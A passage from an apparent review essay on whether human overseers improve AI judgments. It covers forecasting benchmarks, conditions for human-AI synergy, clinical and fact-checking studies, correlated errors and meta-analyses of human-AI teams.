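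It is also unclear how expert the analysts were on these questions. In a comment on the Arb review, Christian Ruhl, co-author of a white paper on forecasting in government, noted that a specialist on the Horn of Africa might have been predicting the price of the rouble. *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market* (2019) adds that the analysts in the market were volunteers from a small part of the intelligence workforce, and that the market may have attracted better forecasters, in which case typical analysts might do worse. *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports* found that reading analysts' written reports did not, on average, make readers' own forecasts more accurate.

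Arb found few direct tests of generalist forecasters against experts. In the test it considered best, forecasters and health professionals performed about equally well. Only one study, which was unpublished, compared a crowd of forecasters with a crowd of experts, and the forecasters had an advantage of about 3%.

In Philip Tetlock's 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*, the "dilettantes" who matched specialists were themselves experts with doctorates, forecasting outside their own specialism. Undergraduates did far worse than either group. This result is narrower than the claim people often cite it for, that generalists match experts. Deep specialist knowledge may add little to political forecasts, while general education and background knowledge still add a lot. For oversight, this would favour replacing a cardiologist with a well-trained generalist doctor more than with a clerk.

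### Forecasting AI progress

Arb also suggested, with only 40% confidence, that expertise might help more in technical fields such as machine learning. Recent forecasts of AI progress partly support this. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared forecasts from several groups with 18 months of results. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most, AI experts underestimated it less, and AI company leaders slightly overestimated it. For example, superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but they had passed that by July.

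People usually draw the opposite lesson from the Good Judgment Project. A likely reason for the difference is that the standard procedure starts from historical rates and trends, and AI progress sped up in 2024. Todd, a writer on AI who was more bullish than most, made a similar mistake. In early 2025 it wasn't clear whether the faster trend would last, so many of Todd's forecasts fell halfway between the old trend and the new one. Someone who understood why progress had sped up would have had better reason to expect the faster trend to continue.

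Todd's comparison is still a weak test of expertise. The forecasts all depended on the same trend, so a group that was right about it would look good on every question. AI researchers also made one of the worst errors. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 of them, the median forecast for when AI would solve an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems, a set of famous unsolved questions in mathematics, was about 2054. Todd notes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026.

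Some forecasts were accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports that the median forecast for FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, was 40% by the end of 2025, and the result was 40.7%. But the median forecast for Cybench, a cybersecurity benchmark, was 62%, which was 20 points too low.

### How well models forecast alone

Language models now forecast well enough to raise the question that engines raised in chess. The main comparison is ForecastBench, a benchmark from the Forecasting Research Institute. According to Epoch AI, half of the benchmark is "market" questions taken from prediction markets and forecasting sites, and half is "dataset" questions generated automatically from sources such as economic statistics. Nobody knows the outcomes when the forecasts are made, so a model can't have memorised the answers. Scores here use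 the halved version of the Brier score.

In October 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* gave superforecasters a score of 0.081, ahead of the best model, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, at 0.101. Models had easily overtaken the public, whose median forecast had fallen from second place to 22nd in about a year. The institute's later update, *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, put the superforecasters' lead at 0.017, down from 0.020, and projected that models would catch up in November 2026.

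AI systems caught up with superforecasters sooner than projected. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (2026) concluded that the best AI systems were about as accurate as the median superforecaster. The evidence fits parity better than a lead for AI. The main weakness is that the latest models and the original superforecasters answered different questions, so the comparison depends on a statistical adjustment for difficulty that becomes less reliable with time. The institute planned to collect new superforecaster predictions in autumn 2026.

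Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' services and so has an interest in the answer, has objected to the parity claim. Its *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* (2026) reported a clear lead for superforecasters on market questions that spring, with a score of 0.039 against 0.059 for the best AI (lower is better). Its more basic objection, in *Not So Fast*, is that a system could score well on those questions by copying the current market price, which forecasters can see. GPT-4.5's answers had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it saw.

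Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, tested whether forecasters on ForecastBench improved on the market prices they were shown. By 11 August 2026, ForecastBench had tested 527 forecasters, most of them AI systems. Of those with enough resolved market questions, 442 scored worse than the market price, and none beat it after Dominus corrected for the number of tests. A system from the company Cassi AI and the superforecaster median came closest. This is discouraging for overseers, because forecasters who already had a good answer usually made it worse by changing it.

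Live tournaments also suggest that models are close to the best people but not clearly ahead. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026) reports that a bot running on Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Sonnet came 33rd of 1,130 in the spring 2026 cup on the forecasting site Metaculus. It also came 33rd among the 54 entrants who answered most of the questions, which put it in the lower half of that group. Stronger models and better software around them have appeared since. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026) estimated in the summer that AI would match the best professionals in about six months.

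ForecastBench also leaves out much of what made the Good Judgment Project successful. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* notes that the benchmark doesn't capture teamwork, advanced pooling or updated forecasts. Models have caught up with superforecasters who each make one forecast, but superforecasters using the full protocol might still do better. However, AI systems can also update and pool their forecasts, and much more cheaply.

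### Do people add anything to the models' forecasts?

Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026), in *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, found no benefit from adding people. They compared forecasts of which of 30 technology projects on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter would raise the most money. Language models made 870 comparisons, pairing every project with every other in both orders. The human forecasters were 346 managers experienced in evaluating business options, and three investors with MBAs who ranked the projects without using technology.

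The best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, put about 79% of pairs of projects in the right order, and the best human about 60%. The model's ranking had a correlation of 0.74 with the true one, while people's correlations ranged from 0.04 to 0.45. Neither pooling many forecasters nor combining people with AI beat the best model. This fits the general meta-analyses, in which people and AI together usually do worse than the better of the two alone. The study covered only 30 projects in one market, so it doesn't show whether people add anything to AI forecasts elsewhere.

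In *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting* (Ming, 2026), 26 three-person teams forecast events on the prediction market Polymarket, and 14 of the teams had access to a language model. Team members could talk to each other but entered their own forecasts. Ming scored forecasts with the halved Brier score multiplied by 100, so lower is better and always saying 50% would score 25. People without AI averaged 14.7, the models alone averaged 5.5, and the market scored 3.5. Averages like these can hide large differences between people.

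Ming sorted the 42 people with AI into three groups by how they had used it:

| How they used the model | People | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly adopted its answer | 24 | 10.4 |
| Used it to check a guess they had already made | 9 | 31.7 |
| Reasoned back and forth with it | 9 | 3.8 |

The average across the groups, weighted by size, is about 13.6, slightly better than people alone and far worse than the models alone. The nine people who reasoned with the model did better than any of the models. They did not do better than the market, although the paper's wording implies they did. The nine who used the model to check their own guesses did worse than they would have by forecasting 50% every time.

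The score in the middle row may not count against protocols like the clerk's, in which the overseer commits to an answer before seeing the AI's. These people decided for themselves how to use the model, and no rule stopped them from treating it as confirmation. The clerk's procedure would have required them to hold the answer when theirs differed from the model's.

Among people forecasting without AI, those with higher cognitive ability made smaller errors (a correlation of about −0.45 between ability and error). Among people with AI, that correlation was only −0.10, much as chess ratings stopped predicting results in centaur games. Perspective-taking, the tendency to consider other people's points of view, did predict smaller errors in this group, with a correlation of −0.32. Curiosity and intellectual humility were also correlated with smaller errors, but this could have been due to chance.

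The title's claim about benchmarks goes further than the data. The comparison is with human cognitive ability, which Ming treats as the counterpart of a benchmark score, and Ming did not test whether teams with a better model forecast better. Perspective-taking was also one of several traits that Ming tried, and team members answered the same questions together, so their results aren't fully independent. The pilot is more useful for suggesting hypotheses than for justifying the selection of overseers for curiosity.

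Ming also changed the protocol for a separate group of 30 people, whose model asked questions instead of giving answers. Nine of the 30 reasoned back and forth with it, compared with 9 of the 42 in the main study, a difference that could easily be chance. The people who would have copied the model's answer now had to forecast for themselves, and their average score worsened from 10.4 to 14.9.

### When a weaker forecaster still helps

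A forecaster can be less accurate than its partner and still improve the joint forecast. Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji (2026), in *When Do Language Models Add Value?*, work out the condition for this. Their case has the usual roles reversed, with a weaker model helping a stronger crowd or market. They start from the crowd's forecast and move some fraction λ of the way towards the model's:

combined forecast = crowd + λ × (model − crowd)

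Let d be the model's forecast minus the crowd's, and e the crowd's forecast minus the outcome (1 or 0). The best fraction, and the resulting improvement in the halved Brier score, are

λ = −average(d × e) / average(d²)

improvement = [average(d × e)]² / average(d²)

Suppose that on many questions the crowd's forecast is 70% and the model's is 55%, and that 65% of the events happen. The model scores 0.2375, which is worse than the crowd's 0.2300. But d is −0.15 and the average of e is 0.05, so the best λ is one third. Moving the crowd's forecast a third of the way toward the model's gives 65% and a score of 0.2275, better than either alone. If 70% of the events had happened, the best λ would have been zero, because the model's forecast could not have improved on the crowd's.

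Tiwari and colleagues tested this on 4,974 questions, learning the weights from earlier questions whose outcomes were already known. The best of their four models had a Brier score about 25% worse than the markets, crowds and statistical forecasts it was meant to improve. Adding the models' forecasts to these still lowered the error by 3.35%. The models made larger corrections where markets or crowds were small, perhaps because smaller groups had left more information unused. The models were open-weight, answered without a web search, and were well behind the best available.

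The same algebra applies when a person is the weaker partner. An overseer who knows less than a model can still improve its answers if they tend to disagree in the right direction when the model is wrong. The result then depends heavily on how much weight the disagreement gets. An overseer who can override the model is using a λ of 1, which gives the worst of the three scores in the example. If the protocol instead moved the answer only a third of the way toward the overseer's, a weight estimated from past cases, the same person's judgment would improve it.

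The order of the steps also matters. When the models were given the existing forecast before making their own, the possible improvement fell by about half, from 0.00153 to 0.00072. The hybrid confirmation tree, a decision rule that calls in a second person when the first person and the AI disagree, likewise depends on those two answering separately.

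## When can a human and an AI together beat the AI alone?

Moving a forecast a third of the way towards the overseer's view works for probabilities, but most oversight ends in accepting or rejecting an answer. Suppose an overseer and an AI each answer the same yes-or-no question. They disagree only when exactly one of them is right. If the overseer changes the AI's answer only in those cases, each change corrects an error when the overseer is right and introduces one when the AI is right.

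Call the AI's accuracy a and the accuracy of the overseer's own answers h. Two more numbers describe how the overseer settles disagreements:

- r is the share of the AI's errors that the overseer corrects, among those where the overseer's own answer was right;
- s is the share of the AI's right answers that the overseer overturns, among those where the overseer's own answer was wrong.

Suppose also that the errors are independent, so the AI is equally likely to be wrong whether or not the overseer is. Then

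final accuracy = a + r(1 − a)h − s·a(1 − h)

The second term is the errors corrected, and the third is the right answers spoiled. The final answers beat the AI's when the overseer corrects more than they spoil, which means that

r/s > [a/(1 − a)] × [(1 − h)/h]

The right-hand side is the odds that the AI is right multiplied by the odds that the overseer is wrong. If the overseer overrides the AI at random, or at every disagreement, r equals s and the ratio is 1, which is enough only if the overseer is more accurate than the AI. Synergy also requires beating the human alone, but this follows from beating the AI when the AI is more accurate than the human.

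Here is what the condition requires over 1,000 questions:

| AI accuracy | Overseer accuracy | Only the human right | Only the AI right | r/s needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 70% | 140 | 240 | 1.7 |
| 95% | 70% | 35 | 285 | 8.1 |
| 99% | 70% | 7 | 297 | 42 |
| 95% | 90% | 45 | 95 | 2.1 |
| 99% | 90% | 9 | 99 | 11 |

In the second row, the AI makes 50 errors, and the overseer's own answer is right on 35 of them. Suppose the overseer corrects 28 of those 35, so r is 0.8. The overseer also wrongly disagrees with 285 of the AI's right answers, and must overturn fewer than 28 of them for the pair to beat the AI alone. With the 99% AI, an overseer with the same r corrects five or six errors and can overturn no more than five of the 297 right answers they disagree with. The largest possible gain also shrinks as the AI improves. An overseer with 70% accuracy who settled every disagreement correctly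 would add 14 points to the 80% AI, but only 0.7 points to the 99% AI.

### What expertise and protocols change

Expertise mainly affects h. Raising h from 0.7 to 0.9 divides the required r/s by 3.9, whatever the AI's accuracy. A protocol mainly affects r and s, because it changes when overseers stick to their own answers. If a protocol cut s from 20% to 5% without lowering r, r/s would rise fourfold, which would help an overseer with h = 0.7 reach the threshold about as much as raising h to 0.9. But if the AI's accuracy improves from 95% to 99%, the required r/s rises by a factor of 5.2, more than either change alone can offset.

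The division between protocol and expertise isn't perfectly clean. The majority vote in the fact-checking study by Jain and colleagues is a protocol, but it raised h from 75.1% to 80.6%. With their model at 87.7%, that would lower the required ratio from 2.4 to 1.7. Experts may also be better at noticing when they don't know enough to judge, which would raise r/s.

The numbers in the table illustrate the condition and don't predict any real overseer's results. They are based on the assumptions that errors are independent, only two answers are possible, r and s stay the same as the AI improves, and all mistakes are equally harmful. If letting a wrong answer through instead does ten times as much harm as rejecting a right one, the required ratio falls to a tenth, from 8.1 to 0.8 in the second row. Overseers can therefore be worth having even when they lower accuracy.

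Researchers already measure r and s under other names. *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) reproduces definitions under which *relative self-reliance* is r and *relative AI reliance* is 1 − s. Studies usually report the two separately, which can make poor oversight look good. For example, if an overseer who is 70% accurate checks an AI that is 95% accurate, with an r of 0.8 and an s of 0.2, the overseer makes the right choice in 80% of each kind of disagreement. But r/s is only 4, and the final answers are 92.1% accurate, about three points worse than the AI's own.

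### Seven clinical studies

*When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) proves a more general version of the condition that doesn't assume independence. *Human correction* means that when the final decision follows the human against the AI, it is right more than half the time. *Algorithmic correction* means the same for final decisions that follow the AI against the human. If the final decision always follows the human and the AI when they agree, synergy occurs exactly when both kinds of correction hold. If the AI is also more accurate than the human, human correction alone is enough.

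In terms of r and s, human correction means that r/s is greater than the number of cases where only the AI is right divided by the number where only the human is. That makes it easy to check. Campagner and colleagues collected counts from seven studies in which clinicians made a diagnosis, saw an AI's diagnosis, and then made a final decision. These are the accuracies they report, with r, s and the ratios worked out from their counts:

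| Study | Clinicians alone | AI alone | Together | r | s | r/s | r/s needed to beat the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | 76% | 80% | 77% | 0.91 | 0.84 | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| Heart traces (ECG) | 59% | 70% | 66% | 0.86 | 0.59 | 1.5 | 2.1 |
| Endoscopy, bleeding risk | 73% | 83% | 78% | 0.85 | 0.63 | 1.3 | 2.1 |
| Endoscopy, inflammation | 78% | 81% | 80% | 0.85 | 0.66 | 1.29 | 1.35 |
| Spinal X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% | 0.90 | 0.19 | 4.7 | 0.9 |
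| Endoscopy, ulcerative colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% | 0.78 | 0.66 | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| Endoscopy, colorectal lesions | 77% | 73% | 80% | 0.64 | 0.23 | 2.7 | 0.7 |

The pair beat both partners in the last three studies, where the clinicians were slightly more accurate than the AI. It did worse than the AI alone in the first four, where the AI was more accurate. Campagner and colleagues call this a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI makes people less willing to correct it.

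The pattern is real, but the counts don't support that explanation. In the four failures, clinicians who had been right kept their answer 85% to 91% of the time when the AI contradicted them, more often than in two of the three successes. The problem was that they also kept their wrong answers 59% to 84% of the time when the AI was right. The knee radiologists were the extreme case, keeping their first diagnosis almost as often when it was wrong as when it was right. More deference to the AI would have helped them. In the bleeding study, the clinicians could have matched the AI by rejecting about 35% of its correct answers when they had initially disagreed, instead of 63%.

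In all seven studies, clinicians had to commit to a diagnosis before they saw the AI's, as in the clerk's first step. People may become attached to an answer they have already given, but the studies don't show whether committing first caused the stubbornness, because none of these data come from clinicians who saw the AI's answer first. Five of the seven studies also used a simulated AI, whose errors may not resemble a real system's. The most impressive result, from the spinal X-rays, came from only seven orthopaedists and 12 images.

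The ulcerative colitis study shows that a human and an AI can together beat either alone without *appropriate reliance*, a common goal in this field that means following the AI more often than not when it is right and overruling it more often than not when it is wrong. The clinicians failed the first requirement, because they overturned two thirds of the AI's right answers that they had disagreed with, yet the pair still beat both partners. The overseer with 92.1% accuracy in the earlier example met both requirements and made the AI's answers worse. Campagner and colleagues show formally that appropriate reliance guarantees synergy only under extra conditions, such as a balance between the two kinds of mistake.

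### Answers that neither partner gave

The simple condition assumes that overseers keep their answer when the AI agrees with them, but clinicians in the ulcerative colitis study sometimes changed theirs. In 52 cases the final decision was right although the clinician and the AI had both been wrong, and in 15 it was wrong although both had been right. Together, these cases account for slightly more than half of the pair's improvement over the clinicians alone. The AI may have contributed little to this part of the improvement, because clinicians might have corrected the same errors just by looking at the video again.

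Campagner and colleagues extend their condition to cover such cases. The number of errors corrected minus the number of right answers spoiled must exceed any net loss from abandoning answers that the human and the AI had both got right.

When a human and an AI separately reach the same answer, their combined evidence can sometimes justify a different one. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a disease that affects one person in 1,000. A doctor and an AI each detect 70% of real cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy people. If only one of them has examined the patient and raises a flag, the chance of disease is still just 6.5%, because healthy people greatly outnumber sick ones. If only probable cases are treated, that isn't enough to justify treatment. But if both flag the patient and their errors are independent, the chance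 is 83%, which is enough.

Changing the answer only when the human and the AI disagree would lose this gain. That could be sensible for the clerk, who has only a verdict to compare, but wasteful for a doctor who can compare probabilities.

### When people and AI make the same mistakes

That example and the table of required ratios both depend heavily on the human's and the AI's errors being independent. People and models often find the same questions hard. If they share errors, there are fewer cases where only the human is right, and fewer where only the AI is right, by the same number. For example, if the 70% overseer correctly answers only 20 of the 50 questions the 95% AI gets wrong, instead of 35, the cases where only the AI is right fall from 285 to 270, and the required ratio rises from 8.1 to 13.5. Shared errors always raise the required ratio when the AI is the more accurate partner,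 and they always lower the highest accuracy the pair could achieve, whichever partner is better.

The overlap between human and AI errors can be large. In the colorectal study, only the clinician was right in 1,494 decisions, compared with about 2,200 expected if the errors were independent. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) found a correlation of 0.41 between the errors of people and models on safety-related tasks. Only the people were right on 12.7% of items, compared with about 22% expected under independence.

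Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, study how someone can safely use an AI whose accuracy they don't know. If people knew exactly how the AI's answers related to their own and to the truth, they could benefit from any new information it gave them. Without that knowledge, they are guaranteed to benefit only under stricter conditions. They will benefit if the AI's predictions track the truth to some minimum degree and its errors are unrelated to the person's or tend to go in the opposite direction. If the errors tend to go in the same direction, the guarantee holds only if the AI is more accurate, the person is less accurate, or both.

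Byun and Wilder measured the correlation for OpenAI's GPT-5 models. It was 0.96 on questions from ForecastBench and 0.22 on predictions of the results of 43 social science experiments. Instructing the model to reason as a contrarian reduced these to 0.50 and −0.34. On the social science experiments, the contrarian model was less accurate alone: its mean squared error rose from 0.0285 to 0.0351. But the error of the best safe combination of its predictions with people's fell from 0.0051 to 0.0049. The gain is tiny, and the comparison is with people alone, so it shows augmentation and not synergy. It does show that a less accurate model can be more useful in combination with people. Of the 12 combinations of prompt and task that they tried, only the contrarian prompt on the social science experiments made the correlation negative.

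People also tend to ignore the overlap between the AI's information and their own. If an overseer reads an X-ray report and an AI's summary of it supports their reading, they may feel doubly sure, although they have only one piece of evidence. Economists call this *correlation neglect*. Amin and colleagues model a person who makes this mistake, and they express the effect of AI help as the value of the new information minus the loss from misusing it.

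Whether a human and an AI together beat the AI alone depends on how much of the AI's information the person already has. With little overlap, the AI helps even a person who ignores the overlap. With moderate overlap, a weak AI makes the person's decisions worse, and a stronger one makes them better. With high overlap, showing the person the AI's answer is never best, and the more accurate of the two should decide alone. In all three cases, an AI that keeps improving eventually does better alone if people don't get better at using it.

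Experts could suffer more from this than novices. Amin and colleagues prove that the more someone already knows, the less they gain from an AI, even if they combine the evidence perfectly. An expert is also more likely to have learned from the same textbooks and cases as the model. A clerk who looks up the two drugs independently, in a source the AI hasn't used, might know less but add more new information.

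### Why no fixed rule always works

Since people settle disagreements badly, an organisation might prefer a formula, such as following whichever of the human and the AI is more confident, or averaging their probabilities. Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) prove in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* that no such formula is safe in every situation.

Peng and colleagues prove a theorem about yes-or-no decisions by two or more perfectly calibrated agents. A rule takes the agents' probabilities for a case and returns yes or no. They call a rule *reliable* if it is always at least as accurate as the least accurate agent, whatever the cases are like. Although this is a very weak requirement, they prove that every reliable rule essentially always follows the same agent. Any rule that sometimes follows one agent and sometimes another will, in some situations, be less accurate than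 all of them.

An example built in the same way as their proof shows how this can happen. A doctor and an AI assess 240 patients, and the rule is to follow whoever is more confident:

| Patients | Truth | Doctor's probability of illness | AI's probability of illness | Rule's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | ill | 60% | 30% | healthy |
| 20 | healthy | 60% | 0% | healthy |
| 70 | healthy | 0% | 30% | healthy |
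| 30 | ill | 30% | 60% | healthy |
| 20 | healthy | 0% | 60% | healthy |
| 70 | healthy | 30% | 0% | healthy |

The doctor and the AI are both calibrated. The doctor gives 50 patients a 60% chance of being ill, and 30 of them are. The doctor gives another 100 patients a 30% chance, and 30 of them are ill. The same is true of the AI. Each alone makes 50 mistakes, for an accuracy of 79%. The rule misses all 60 ill patients and is 75% accurate. In the first row, for example, the AI is 70% sure that the patient is healthy and the doctor is only 60% sure that the patient is ill, so the rule follows the AI. Averaging the probabilities gives the same answers.

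Yet together they have enough information to get every patient right. Whenever one says 60% and the other 30%, the patient is ill. Nobody could learn this from either one's track record alone, but anyone who compared both sets of predictions with the outcomes would soon notice. Peng and colleagues therefore conclude that a guarantee requires either independent errors or data on how the agents' predictions relate to each other and to the truth. Independence is hard to ensure between a person and an AI, so organisations mostly need the data.

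The theorem leaves one exception, which is that following an agent is safe when it is calibrated and completely certain, because it is then right. Peng and colleagues suggest that one partner could make the decisions while the other overrides only obvious mistakes. An overseer who did this perfectly would have an s of zero, so even rare corrections would improve on the AI alone. Being 95% sure isn't enough, because an overseer who is right in 95% of such cases overall may be right much less often when a strong AI disagrees.

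Real people are sometimes certain and wrong, and even a few such mistakes can cancel the benefit of their corrections. Suppose an overseer with 70% accuracy checks the 99% accurate AI and overrides it only when certain, correcting a tenth of the errors they could correct. To beat the AI alone, they must override less than a quarter of one per cent of the right answers they disagree with. An override rule based on a visible fact, such as the wrong drug name in the answer, is more likely to achieve this than one based on how sure the overseer feels.

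The theorem doesn't prove that synergy is rare, because it covers every conceivable set of cases, including contrived ones like the 240 patients. A rule that fails on contrived cases may work well in a particular hospital. The theorem also applies only when the score counts right and wrong answers. For squared error, which the Brier score uses, averaging the probabilities never does worse than the worst agent.

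### How pairs have done on average

A 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, which drew 370 comparisons from 106 experiments, shows how common ways of combining people and AI work in practice. It is now mainly of historical interest because it covers studies published between January 2020 and June 2023, most of which used AI that classified or predicted things rather than generating text.

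Experiments measure performance in different units, so the researchers converted each result to *Hedges' g*. This is the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation, with a correction for small samples. The correction shrinks the result by about 2% when each group has 20 people. If test scores have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, a g of 0.5 is a difference of 5 points. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

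On average, people with AI beat people alone by 0.64 but fell short of the better partner alone by 0.23 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). The pair beat the human alone by 0.46 when the human was the better partner, but did worse than the AI alone by 0.54 when the AI was better.

Vaccaro and colleagues describe a set of experiments that used the same design for different tasks, with an AI that was 73% accurate. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people got 55% right alone and 69% with the AI, which was less than the AI alone. In classifying pictures of birds, people got 81% right alone and 90% with the AI. If errors were independent, the required ratio to beat the AI would be 2.2 for the reviews and 0.6 for the birds.

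Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. Another, simpler reason is that the human made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems. A person who is better than the AI can guarantee a decent result by ignoring it, and can improve on that result by accepting its advice in the few cases where they are very unsure. A person who is worse than the AI could match it by never overriding it, but people whose job is to decide rarely do that.

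The successor, AutoAnalysis, covers generative AI. AI agents keep it up to date by searching for new papers, deciding which qualify, and extracting the numbers. By 26 October 2026, it held 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers, which gave the averages quoted at the start: people working with AI had a gain of 0.53 over people alone and a shortfall of 0.35 against whichever of the two did better alone. Almost none of the studies were in the earlier meta-analysis, so this is close to an independent replication with much stronger AI.

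The shortfall is the less reliable figure because it comes from only 54 experiments. When Vaccaro and colleagues left out eight experiments with unusual results, it dropped from 0.35 to 0.20 but remained statistically significant. The augmentation figure also has a weakness. Smaller experiments reported larger gains, which can be a sign that small studies with disappointing results went unpublished. The researchers themselves checked the AI agents' work on only 30 papers at each stage.

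Neither average predicts how a particular protocol will perform. About 93% of the variation in both sets of results reflects real differences between studies rather than chance, according to Vaccaro and colleagues. Some pairs did achieve synergy, and knowing what they had in common would be more useful than the averages.

### Does dividing the work help?

One way a human and an AI might beat the AI alone is to divide the task, with each handling different parts instead of both answering the whole question. In the 2024 meta-analysis, the three experiments of this kind showed an average gain of 0.22 over whichever of the two did better alone, but with so few results the true effect could easily be negative.

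In two of the three experiments, people and AI together clearly did better than either alone. In one, physiotherapists reviewed an AI's analysis of a patient and gave feedback on particular features before the AI made its assessment. With this feedback, the AI was 93% accurate, compared with 87% without it and 75% for the therapists. In another, a model classified the images on which its confidence was predicted to exceed a person's, and people classified the rest. Together they reached 84% accuracy, compared with 75% for the model alone and 67% for people alone. In the third experiment, people edited AI-written summaries. The edited summaries scored 5.5 out of 7, lower than the 5.8 for summaries that people wrote themselves.

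The image experiment used *routing*, a rule that decides which cases go to the AI and which to a human. Under the r/s condition, routing can help even if overseers get no better at settling disagreements. Suppose an AI that is 95% accurate can sort 1,000 questions into 800 on which it is 99% accurate and 200 on which it is 79% accurate. An overseer with 70% accuracy needs an r/s ratio of 8.1 on all 1,000 questions, but only 1.6 on the 200 harder ones. No human reviews the other 800, so nobody can turn a correct AI answer into a wrong one there. The benefit shrinks if people find the same questions hard. If the overseer's accuracy on the 200 falls to 50%, the required ratio rises to 3.8.

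By October 2026 there was more evidence in favour of dividing the work. Vaccaro and colleagues found that experiments with some division of labour showed larger gains over people alone (p = 0.005) and compared more favourably with the better of the human or the AI working alone (p = 0.031). A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if there were no real difference.

These findings don't show that dividing the work caused the better results, because nobody randomly assigned which experiments would divide it. Researchers probably divide the work when a task splits naturally into parts that suit people and parts that suit AI, and pairs might do well on such tasks under any protocol. The experiments may also differ in their participants, AI systems and measures of success. Vaccaro and colleagues analyzed each characteristic separately, so their analyses can't isolate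 the effect of dividing the work. They also tested many characteristics without adjusting for the number of tests, so a p-value of 0.031 is weak evidence. They treat the results as hypotheses for future experiments. A proper test would give similar people the same task and the same AI, and randomly choose which of them divide the work with it.

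## Which ways of giving overseers AI help improve their judgments?

Several recent experiments come close to that test. They keep the task and the AI the same and change one part of the protocol: what overseers see, when they see it, which cases reach them, or the rule for combining their answers with the AI's.

### Evidence or verdicts?

The fact-checking study by Jain and colleagues compares the most displays. Its model splits a sentence into separate claims, searches the web, picks out quotations, reasons about each claim and rates the sentence. It repeats this process 50 times. The most common rating becomes the verdict, and the share of runs that produced it becomes the confidence score.

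Nine groups of raters saw different parts of this output, and a tenth worked without help, with about 72 people in each group. The main comparison covers the 280 sentences on which the model's confidence was lowest, where its verdicts were only 60.5% accurate. Raters without help judged 69.3% of these correctly, and raters who saw the search results and quotations, but no reasoning or verdict, judged 73.3% correctly. No other display clearly improved accuracy.

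Showing raters more of the output had two effects that roughly cancelled out. When the verdict was right, raters who saw it along with the evidence and reasoning were 86% accurate, compared with 79.3% for those who saw only the evidence. When the verdict was wrong, raters who saw all three did significantly worse than raters without help, who were 61.5% accurate, while the evidence-only group was 64.0% accurate. This is probably because a wrong verdict can only mislead raters, but they can still use a good quotation that the model has misinterpreted.

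By a later round the pool of raters had practised, and their unassisted accuracy across all 1,918 sentences had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. The evidence no longer made a detectable difference on the hard sentences. The full output, with its verdict and confidence score, hadn't helped the raters as beginners, and now that they had gained process skill, it lowered their accuracy. An organisation that chooses a display by testing it on new recruits would have to test it again a few months later.

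### The disappearing "I don't know"

An overseer can withhold judgment on some answers instead of accepting or rejecting them. The clerk in the first example holds any answer the procedure can't confirm, and a doctor can ask for another test. But Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, found that people rarely withhold judgment once an AI's answer is available.

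The five experiments had 3,132 participants, who were asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*. Everyone could leave a question blank or write that they didn't know. Some could consult an AI model, and the researchers chose questions that this model nearly always got wrong.

In the fourth experiment, half the participants also gained 10 cents for each right answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one. These are the results, with the share of wrong answers worked out from the other two:

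| Condition | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 28% | 40% | 32% |
| AI available | 11% | 87% | 2% |
| No AI, money at stake | 27% | 32% | 41% |
| AI available, money at stake | 16% | 76% | 8% |

By these figures, when money was at stake, people who could consult the AI lost about 36 cents on average over the six questions, while people without it lost about 3 cents. Anyone who left every question blank would have lost nothing.

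The money did make people more careful. They consulted the AI on an average of 4.5 of the six questions instead of 5.3, and were right slightly more often. In the next experiment, the advice appeared automatically, and people again rarely answered "I don't know" (1% of answers without money at stake and 7% with it). Access to AI also made people far more confident. In the experiment that measured this, it raised average confidence from 30 to 76 on a 100-point scale among people with no money at stake.

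The AI was almost always wrong, so Marcoccia and colleagues argue that people can't have been sensibly delegating to a reliable tool. But the participants had little reason to suspect it was so unreliable. Several newer models got most of the same questions right when the researchers tried them, so it wasn't foolish to expect a decent answer. The experiments also don't show whether people stop saying "I don't know" to the same degree when the AI is usually right, which is the more common situation in oversight.

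Even so, people who didn't know the turtle's colour stopped treating their ignorance as a reason to hold back. If a protocol relies on overseers to volunteer their doubts, they may therefore report very few. The clerk's procedure avoids this by stating when to hold an answer, whether or not the clerk feels unsure.

### Reviewing what an agent did

Checking an AI agent is harder than checking a single answer, because the agent may have taken dozens of steps and any of them could be wrong. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how people review Magentic-UI, a Microsoft agent that carries out tasks in a web browser. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

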